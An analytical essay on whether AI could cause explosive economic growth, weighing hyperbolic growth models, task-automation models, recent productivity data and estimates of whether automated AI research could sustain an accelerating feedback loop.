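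In these data, population grew about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while income per person grew by only about 40%. Population growth therefore accounts for more than nine-tenths of the growth in output, measured in doublings. For most of its length, the output series is the population series with a small adjustment, so it can't separately confirm the hyperbolic pattern.

De Long instead estimated past incomes by taking the relationship between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War and applying it to the previous million years. His income figures rise substantially between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates fall slightly. De Long also quadrupled growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied products, but made no similar correction for earlier centuries, which makes the recent acceleration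 look sharper.

Even the published population estimates, which rarely differ by more than 30%, are less independent than their agreement suggests. Roodman explains that authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. For the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, Hanson preferred an estimate of half a million people, but when Roodman multiplied the land area by the population density given in the source, he got 9.65 million.

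Kremer anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors should hide his pattern, because underestimating the population at one date makes growth from that date look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. He also argued that the compilers of his main source believed in bursts of growth followed by plateaus, so their theory would not have led them to produce a smooth acceleration. These are good reasons to believe that growth sped up over the long run. But they don't support the estimates of income before 1500, and neither does Roodman's rescaling test, because it keeps the interpolated pattern.

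### One law or several accelerations

Garfinkel's other complaint is harder to settle because the record has so few data points. For example, Kremer found no break at the Industrial Revolution when he tested his full series, but he found one in 1800 when he ended the series in 1960.

Research on productivity gives some support to the idea of separate accelerations. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts, which corresponds to p = 0 in the core equation. These amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found additive growth across countries and periods, and showed that an additive model forecasts productivity better over long horizons than an exponential one. Productivity is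 only one part of world output, so this doesn't refute Roodman directly. But if technology improves by constant amounts between rare jumps, its percentage growth rate falls most of the time.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. Under a smooth law, a larger economy automatically grows faster. If history consists of separate jumps, the next one needs its own cause, and the dates of three earlier jumps are weak evidence of when that cause will arrive.

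Defenders of the smooth law argue that it is simpler than models with sudden breaks. Roodman warns against adding a break to the theory whenever the data depart from it, and Kremer complains that models with breaks rarely predict when the breaks will occur. Such models also treat the millennia that produced the wheel and the plough as stagnation. But a simple law is credible when it predicts new data, and this one has fit the data since 1960 badly.

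A more modest reply doesn't need the smooth law. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* includes an argument from ignorance: growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, so it would be rash to rule out another acceleration. This argument supports giving explosive growth some probability, but it can't be used to estimate when it would happen.

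### Whether AI could restore the loop

The blogger Scott Alexander, building on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, used Kremer's loop to explain both the old acceleration and its end. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who produced more ideas. This stopped around 1960 because richer parents no longer had more children. Machines replaced some of the missing labour but couldn't produce ideas. AI that could do research would restart the loop, even if it were no smarter than people, because more output would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

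Coefficient Giving describes a closely related argument. In many standard growth models, assuming that capital can replace labour very effectively is enough to produce explosive growth.

The historical record supports one part of the argument, that more minds have tended to produce more ideas. The rest of the argument assumes that AI will replace human researchers almost completely, because otherwise the number of people would still limit the feedback loop, and that owners of the extra output will spend it on AI research. In Kremer's model, population responded to food without anyone planning it, whereas building data centres depends on prices, profits and permission.

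These extrapolations also assume that additional AI researchers are as useful as additional people were. Kremer noted that people in larger populations may duplicate more of one another's work, and thousands of copies of one AI system might duplicate much more.

Ideas may also be getting harder to find. Roodman gives an approximate formula that connects B to φ, which measures how the return on research investment changes as technology advances:

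φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

His B of 0.55 gives φ of about 0.2, so returns stay roughly constant. But when he adapts US evidence for 1930–2015 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, he gets φ of about −3, which means that each advance makes the next one much harder to achieve. Putting −3 into the formula gives B of about 0.15. The formula assumes that the loop is fully restored, with every input, including labour, growing with output. Even so, starting from the growth rate of 2000–2019, the singularity would be about 180 years away, in about 2200.

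AI could raise growth above that starting rate and bring the date forward, but Roodman's equation has no variable for AI. His 2047 date comes from extending a trend that population growth drove for most of its length. If AI restores the loop, the timing will depend on when AI systems can do the research and how much they cost to run, neither of which can be inferred from twelve thousand years of output figures.

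## Economists' models of growth when AI automates work

Roodman's equation treats the whole economy as a single growing quantity. Economists who study automation instead divide work into tasks, assign each task to people or machines, and calculate how output changes as machines take over more tasks. Their results range from an unnoticeable rise in growth to infinite income around 2060. Much of the disagreement is about how well an economy can do without the tasks that machines can't yet perform.

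### Easy and hard substitution

A production function is a formula for the output that a firm or an economy gets from inputs such as labour, machines and technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers swap one input for another. If an input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, they use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The cheaper input's share of spending therefore rises when σ is above 1 and falls when σ is below 1.

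Suppose a polling company spends half its budget on interviewing people and half on analysing the answers, and software then makes the analysis a thousand times cheaper. The company keeps the same budget and can move money freely between the two tasks. A standard production function with a constant σ gives these results.

| σ | Output when analysis is 1,000 times cheaper | Output when it is 1,000,000 times cheaper | Budget share of analysis at 1,000 times cheaper |
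|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | 2 times | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times | 3% |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | 50% |
| 2 | 500 times | 500,000 times | 99.9% |

With σ = 0.5, output can never exceed four times its old level, because the company still has to pay people to conduct interviews. The second thousandfold price cut adds only 6% to output. With σ = 2, the company mostly stops interviewing and uses the cheap analysis another way, for instance on opinions people have already posted online.

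Economists call a task like interviewing a "weak link". The economist William Baumol described the effect of weak links on whole economies in 1967, under the name "cost disease". For example, as farming became much more productive, food became cheap and agriculture shrank to a small share of the economy. Growth then depended more on sectors that were hard to improve.

### When automation gives steady growth

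Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built this effect into a model of automation. Let β be the share of tasks that machines perform, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and software) and L the amount of labour. Output is

Y = [β^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Within an automated task, capital fully replaces labour. But the tasks themselves are hard to substitute for one another, so σ is below 1. Even with unlimited capital, output can't exceed

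L(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, this ceiling depends on the share of automated tasks as follows.

| Tasks that machines perform | Highest possible output, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

Weak links, the tasks that still need human workers, limit output and so delay the gains from automation. The gains are still enormous if enough tasks are automated, because the same workers can then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the limit on output.

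If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises at a constant percentage rate. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives long-run growth of about 2%. The economy gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it. In one simulation, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run, although the share of tasks they perform shrinks towards zero.

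This could explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. But the steady path requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines also get better at tasks they already perform, as tractors did, either growth or capital's share of income tends to rise. Aghion and colleagues also assumed the pace of automation, because economists didn't know enough to derive it.

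### When automation gives a blow-up

The same authors distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Full automation of ordinary production is enough for Type I. Labour drops out, so output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and capital wears out at rate δ, then

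growth rate = g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of technology. As long as technology keeps improving by a constant percentage, the growth rate of output itself grows exponentially.

Type II needs the loop to run through research. If machines do all the research,

dA/dt = KA^φ

where φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery, as in Roodman's formula. Better technology raises output, part of the output becomes new machines, and those machines do more research. If φ is above 0, the loop has a blow-up date. If φ is 0 or below, it doesn't.

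If tasks are easier to substitute, with σ = 1, a blow-up is possible even when people still do part of the work. Suppose machines perform the same share of tasks in production and research, and output is proportional to technology. Under the paper's condition, a blow-up then requires machines to perform more than a third of all tasks if φ is 0.5, more than half if φ is 0, and more than four-fifths if φ is −3, roughly the value Roodman derived from US evidence. With σ below 1, automating 99% of tasks isn't enough to cause a blow-up.

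The original proof of this condition contained an error, but the result stands. In a note on his copy, Charles Jones credits the economist Phil Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, and links to another proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Full automation may not be enough either. Good ideas may become scarcer as researchers use up the easy ones, and Aghion and colleagues point out that a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond". Physical laws also limit some essential inputs. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. Economic growth did not speed up over that period, which is consistent with computing being one of many necessary tasks, with the slower-improving ones holding back output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that human labour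 could remain necessary even with unlimited computing power, if the cost of automating at least one essential physical task were infinite.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus asked how an approaching growth explosion would show up in economic statistics. He divided the economy's inputs into information capital, which improves rapidly, and everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above 1, information capital comes to dominate production and growth accelerates without limit.

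In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the workforce doesn't grow. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, although nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. This is a Type I explosion. Nordhaus set the practical threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year.

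He tested six predictions on US data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of them every month and adds other indicators. The last column gives its assessment dated 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to estimate |
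| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising faster and faster | Slowly falling since 1960 | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, though computers' share had slipped | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
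| Productivity gains missing from the statistics | Fast growth in industries that use computers | No broad rise | Dropped until better data exist |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with falling prices. Across 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012, they shifted slightly away from these goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

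He concluded that the singularity "is not near", and extrapolated the two positive indicators to put it about a century or more away. In his simulation, for example, growth took off when capital's share reached 80%, which the extrapolation puts at around 2100. This is weak evidence against an earlier date, because both extrapolations assume that the shares keep rising at their old pace, while the hypothesis being tested is that change will speed up. His own simulation also runs for decades before growth changes dramatically.

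The predictions are also uncertain. Nordhaus expected capital per unit of output to rise, while the Stanford researchers expect it to fall eventually, because each machine would produce more and more. Part of the difference arises because Nordhaus adjusted capital for quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts as two. Whether a rising or a falling ratio would be evidence of acceleration therefore depends partly on how capital is measured, which readers of the statistics could easily miss.

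Of Stanford's twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. Real interest rates have moved from neutral to mild since an earlier edition of the tracker. The researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate how far each indicator might move by chance from its 2010 level. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong.

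If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, about two or three of the twelve would be rated mild or strong by chance, fewer than the six that were. But many of the indicators measure overlapping things. The method also, by design, counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, and both strong ratings come from trends that began before 2019. The researchers see "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

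### Forecasts of explosive growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months. Davidson considers such growth a serious possibility this century if AI can replace human workers broadly, including in research.

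In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. Their central argument is that the economy has increasing returns to scale. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output if technology stays the same, but more workers also improve technology, so output should more than double. If extra output can buy AI workers, this restores the loop between output and ideas that Alexander described. After weighing nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, they find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted.

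Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, released the GATE model in 2025 to simulate a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI perform more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The main parameters include the computing power needed for full automation and how hard it is to substitute one task for another.

People often attribute to GATE the result that growth exceeds 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The share of tasks alone can't produce this figure. With σ = 0.5, automating 30% of tasks can at most roughly double output, as the table above shows. An economy growing by 20% a year doubles in just under four years. So AI would have to take over those tasks within about four years, or growth would need another source, such as a burst of investment or faster technical progress. Spread over thirty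 years, the same automation would add about 2.4% a year. Forecasts of this kind therefore need evidence about the speed of automation, which depends on adoption by businesses as well as on what AI systems can do.

### How much weak links slow the explosion

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford tried to measure these forces in past US data before projecting them forward. They start from the observation that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

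They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. An earlier abstract, posted by Marginal Revolution (2026), gave at least 5 points for a slightly different comparison. If the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023. The tasks still done by workers would have been weak links, limiting the gains from better machines on the tasks already automated.

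These results depend on two steps that are easy to question. The authors assume that firms automate the tasks where labour costs are above average, and they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each year. They call the second step a "heroic measurement" and mark their figures as preliminary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk from February 2026, puts automation's contribution to past growth at about half.

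In the model's projections, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the automation pattern of the whole business sector, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060. The model therefore also has a blow-up date, which weak links only postpone until machines take over the last of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits but bring the dangers forward, since damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it.

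Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's framework but predicts earlier automation. In the fastest scenario it discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040, whereas the post itself predicts at least 30%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes weak links. Past data can help estimate how strong weak links are, but can't show how soon AI will be able to do the work people still do.

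Another reply accepts that measured output may grow slowly but disputes how much this matters. Coey (2025) argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards while total measured growth stagnates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that factories, buildings and infrastructure could expand hugely even if cost disease held down GDP. This is a fair objection to using GDP to measure AI's power. It also makes the explosive view harder to refute, so anyone who relies on this objection should name another statistic that would reveal the change.

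The economist Daron Acemoglu gives much lower figures for the near term. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the cost savings on those tasks. Jones and Tonetti report his 2024 estimate as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives his estimate of the GDP gain as about 0.7–1.6% over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his choice of data and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

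The two estimates differ sevenfold even though the economists used similar methods, but neither approaches explosive growth. They don't rule it out either, because both cover ten years in which AI takes over a limited set of tasks, and in the weak-links models the large gains arrive only after most tasks are automated.

### Why the elasticity doesn't settle the matter

Nordhaus treated the elasticity between capital and labour as the decisive number, but published estimates of it are too far apart to settle the argument. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of about 0.4–0.5, while *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* cites a range of 0.8–1.5 for automation technologies.

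Even a firm estimate of σ below 1 would not rule out explosive growth. An elasticity estimated from past data describes how the economy responded when people could do many tasks that machines couldn't. Once a machine can do a task, it may replace the worker there completely. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, the data make machines better at more tasks, and the extra output pays for more machines. Output reaches infinity in finite time even though tasks remain hard to substitute for one another. Data or capital alone would produce only finite growth in that model. Nordhaus needed σ above 1 for his explosion because his model had no way for machines to learn the remaining tasks.

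Forecasters therefore need to know whether there are essential tasks that machines will remain unable to do. They can't learn this from past automation trends, because the tasks that matter are the ones nobody has automated yet. AI companies may face a similar bottleneck in their own research, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that scarce computing power may limit even fully automated researchers.

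### What the statistics show so far

AI has clearly changed investment. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that firms spending this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending reveals a belief that a productivity boom is possible. It is evidence of what executives expect, which can be wrong. Railway companies also invested heavily based on beliefs about future traffic, and many went bankrupt.

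Investment in data centres also raises GDP directly, before anyone uses them to produce anything. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, reports an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for about 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Someone fitting a growth model to these figures could mistake this growth for the effect of AI doing people's work, when much of it comes from people building the infrastructure.

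Estimates of US labour productivity (output per hour worked) differ for the same year. The same article gives growth of about 1.9% for 2025, slightly below the long-run average of 2%. According to AllMind's *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He relied partly on a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so the revision lowers employment growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The rest of the gap between the two estimates must have other causes, such as different estimates of output.

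Productivity rose by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). GSFM, an investment firm, attributes most of this rise to spending on AI infrastructure that requires few workers. By contrast, Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who thinks AI is already contributing a lot because output in information and communication technology rose while employment there fell. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent years with 2009, when employers cut labour faster than output fell, and contrasts them with 1995–2000, when output growth rose to about 5% a year.

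Total factor productivity is a better guide here because it leaves out growth from adding machines or hours of work. The preliminary US figure for 2025 is 0.8%, according to Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running*. That is below the 1.0% that Nordhaus reported for 2000–14 when he judged the singularity distant. Revisions could raise or lower the 2025 figure because the statisticians use a much cruder breakdown of capital for the latest year.

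AI can change individual industries even while aggregate growth stays slow. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery in which adoption brought a quick burst of productivity growth in one place, which then ended. Many small bursts at different times can look like steady aggregate growth, and they can also hide a large burst until it spreads.

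The statistics to mid-2026 are compatible with most of these models, since few of them predict exceptional growth this early. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, annual growth takes until 2075 to reach 2.5%, a change that ordinary recessions and recoveries would hide for decades. The faster forecasts can be tested much sooner. If growth rose by a constant proportion each year from 2% in 2026 to 13% in 2040, it would be about 4% in 2031. If it rose to 30% by 2040 instead, it would be about 5% in 2031. The United States has grown that fast during ordinary booms, so a single good year would prove little, but several in a row without a matching surge in investment would be hard to explain by the older pattern of growth.

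## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. If AI systems could do all of this research, progress would speed up, because a company could run far more automated researchers than it could hire people. Progress would keep speeding up only if better AI added to research faster than the remaining ideas got harder to find. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee this. Chips run the software that engineers use to design better chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and that loop has run for decades without an explosion.

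### The research equation

Charles Jones published the standard equation for research in 1995, to describe technology in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δL^a A^(1−b)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent a captures duplicated effort. At a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at a = ½ it takes four times as many. The exponent b captures how much harder ideas get to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

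g = δL^a A^(−b)

If L stays the same and b is above 0, each improvement slows the next one. Jones explained steady technological growth by the growing number of researchers, which offsets this slowdown.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power used for research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

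dA/dt = δC^a A^(1+a−b)

With C fixed, this is the core equation with growth exponent p = 1 + a − b. Better software adds researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by A^a, but it also leaves harder problems, which divides the rate by A^b. Growth therefore speeds up when a is greater than b, that is, when r = a/b is above 1.

This ratio is called the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Eth and Davidson illustrate it with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two of these researchers. The table extends their two examples by one more doubling.

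| Doubling | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months taken | Papers needed, r = 1.71 | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both examples. At r = 0.63, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers to write them, so each doubling takes 50% longer. At r = 1.71, each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last and takes 25% less time. In that case the doubling times add up to 8 months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. With a = 1, the growth exponents are 0.42 and 1.42.

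### Why a small change in r reverses the conclusion

Eth and Davidson expect software progress to be fast from the first day of full automation. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same hardware could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect the number to reach millions within a few years. As a rough guess, software efficiency might then double every month or two, compared with about every six months today.

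The next table starts with a doubling time of 30 days, assumes a = 1 and keeps the hardware fixed.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Software efficiency after 12 months | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 days | 13 times | never |
| 0.7 | 40 days | 46 times | never |
| 0.9 | 32 days | 430 times | never |
| 1 | 30 days | 4,096 times | never |
| 1.1 | 28 days | 2 million times | 16 months |
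| 2 | 21 days | already infinite | 3.4 months |

The second doubling takes only four days longer at r = 0.9 than at r = 1.1, a difference too small to measure reliably. But the effect compounds with each later doubling. After a year, the two cases differ by a factor of almost five thousand, and only the r = 1.1 case has a blow-up date.

Values of r below 1 still allow rapid change. Eth and Davidson estimate that software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year if r were 0.7. They compare this, very roughly, with a year of current AI progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The improvement would come when AI could already do all its own research.

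For a given r, the duplication exponent a affects the speed of growth but not which side of the threshold r is on. At r = 2, halving a from 1 to ½ delays the blow-up from 3.4 months to 6.3 months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the assumption that a is constant. Under that assumption, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. In practice, extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful parallel tasks and combine the results. If a falls as the number of researchers grows, r falls too. The paper still considers a technological explosion probable once research is automated.

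### Estimating r from human research

Forecasters can estimate r before AI does any research by itself. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software eventually grows a/b times as fast. So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Software efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch AI's central estimates of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

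Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. The ratio of these rates gives an r of about 4. They advise particular caution with this figure.

They then adjust these estimates. Some improvements, such as methods that make a finished model run faster, multiply the gains from better training and could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, could double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower that range to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, and researchers in an explosion driven by software alone would not.

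The image recognition estimate comes from data, but the adjustments to it are judgements. The final range, 0.5 to 2, is also centred proportionally on the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes, but say they can't be confident either way.

They also expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limits of software. They think those limits are far above what the first fully automated researchers could do, because humans are probably the first species able to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. Early automated researchers will also probably need far more computing power to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests their training could become much more efficient. These are reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't show how steeply returns would fall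 along the way.

Newer data leave the answer similarly uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve, which range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year at the scale of leading models. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In an older estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. The table combines these figures into rough values of r, assuming that staff grew 2.5-fold a year.

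| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort means staff | r if effort is one-third staff and two-thirds computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The two lower gains cover only pretraining, the long first phase of training, while the two higher ones cover all software improvements. Part of the spread therefore comes from different definitions of software progress. Counting computing power as research effort lowers r by about a sixth, which puts the 2.5-fold estimate below the threshold.

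### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

The substitution L = CA treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also run experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

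The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important, computing power stays fixed, and automation makes labour a million times more abundant. Research effort then doubles at σ = 0.5, rises a thousandfold at σ = 1, and rises about 250,000-fold at σ = 2.

In their 2025 paper on compute bottlenecks, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, so scarce computing power might stop the loop, but no one has measured a σ low enough to show that it would.

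Eth and Davidson give several reasons why limited computing power might not stop AI research from accelerating. Better algorithms can make experiments need less computing power, so the same hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on work that needs little computing power, such as improving scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan its work.

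The case σ = 1 shows most easily how much the first reply matters. If labour makes up a third of research effort and only labour grows with software efficiency, the loop needs r above 3 to sustain itself, because a 1% gain in efficiency adds only a third of a percent to research effort. No value in the table's last column is that high. If the compute needed per experiment falls at the same rate as the compute needed for AI labour, the threshold returns to 1, and the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates give an r above it.

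Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration therefore depends mainly on how large the useful experiments have to be. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to test an idea on a small model, but not the compute needed for an experiment that has to use all the available hardware. Eth and Davidson accept that each new scale of hardware may have given past researchers easy discoveries that nobody could have made before. With fixed hardware, those discoveries would run out.

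### Loops that include chips and the economy

In practice, hardware would probably not stay fixed. AI could design better chips, help build more of them and earn the money to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these technological and economic loops together and finds that growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns.

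Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration on their own can sustain it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in that field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. If only one field improved, its percentage growth rate would fall. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so their percentage growth rates rise.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. This result depends on the combined strength of the loops, which is as hard to measure near its threshold as r is. Davidson and colleagues also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, so it depends on the speed of automation too, as Jones and Tonetti's projections for the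 whole economy did.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, the chip technology loop about 65% and the chip production loop about 80%, with a higher chance for all three together. These figures are informed judgements based on qualitative arguments.

The higher odds for chip technology fit the historical record. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think these may be too high. But even with strong returns, an explosion depends on how long each turn of the loop takes, and designing and manufacturing a new kind of chip takes years.

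### Generation times and the blow-up date

An r above 1 gives a blow-up date only because the research equation uses a power of A. Ord gives a test for any growth law dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) = A² and A₀ = 1, the integral equals 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A log A and A₀ > 1, growth is still superexponential, but the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time.

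Ord suggests that such a law might arise if automated researchers learn a little from one another. If there are A researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, their total output is proportional to A log A. He admits that duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily push progress out of this narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes. AI developers don't improve their systems continuously. They build a model, use it to help develop a successor, and repeat. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the successive generation times. Each generation adds only a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. This requires the sum

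T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

to be finite. The only other requirement is that A keeps growing without limit from one generation to the next.

If every generation takes the same time, infinitely many generations take infinite time, so there is no blow-up date, however large each improvement is. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation takes three months and adds A² to A. The continuous equation reaches infinity after three months. The step-by-step version gives 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 at the end of the first year. The next two generations bring A to about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A remains finite.

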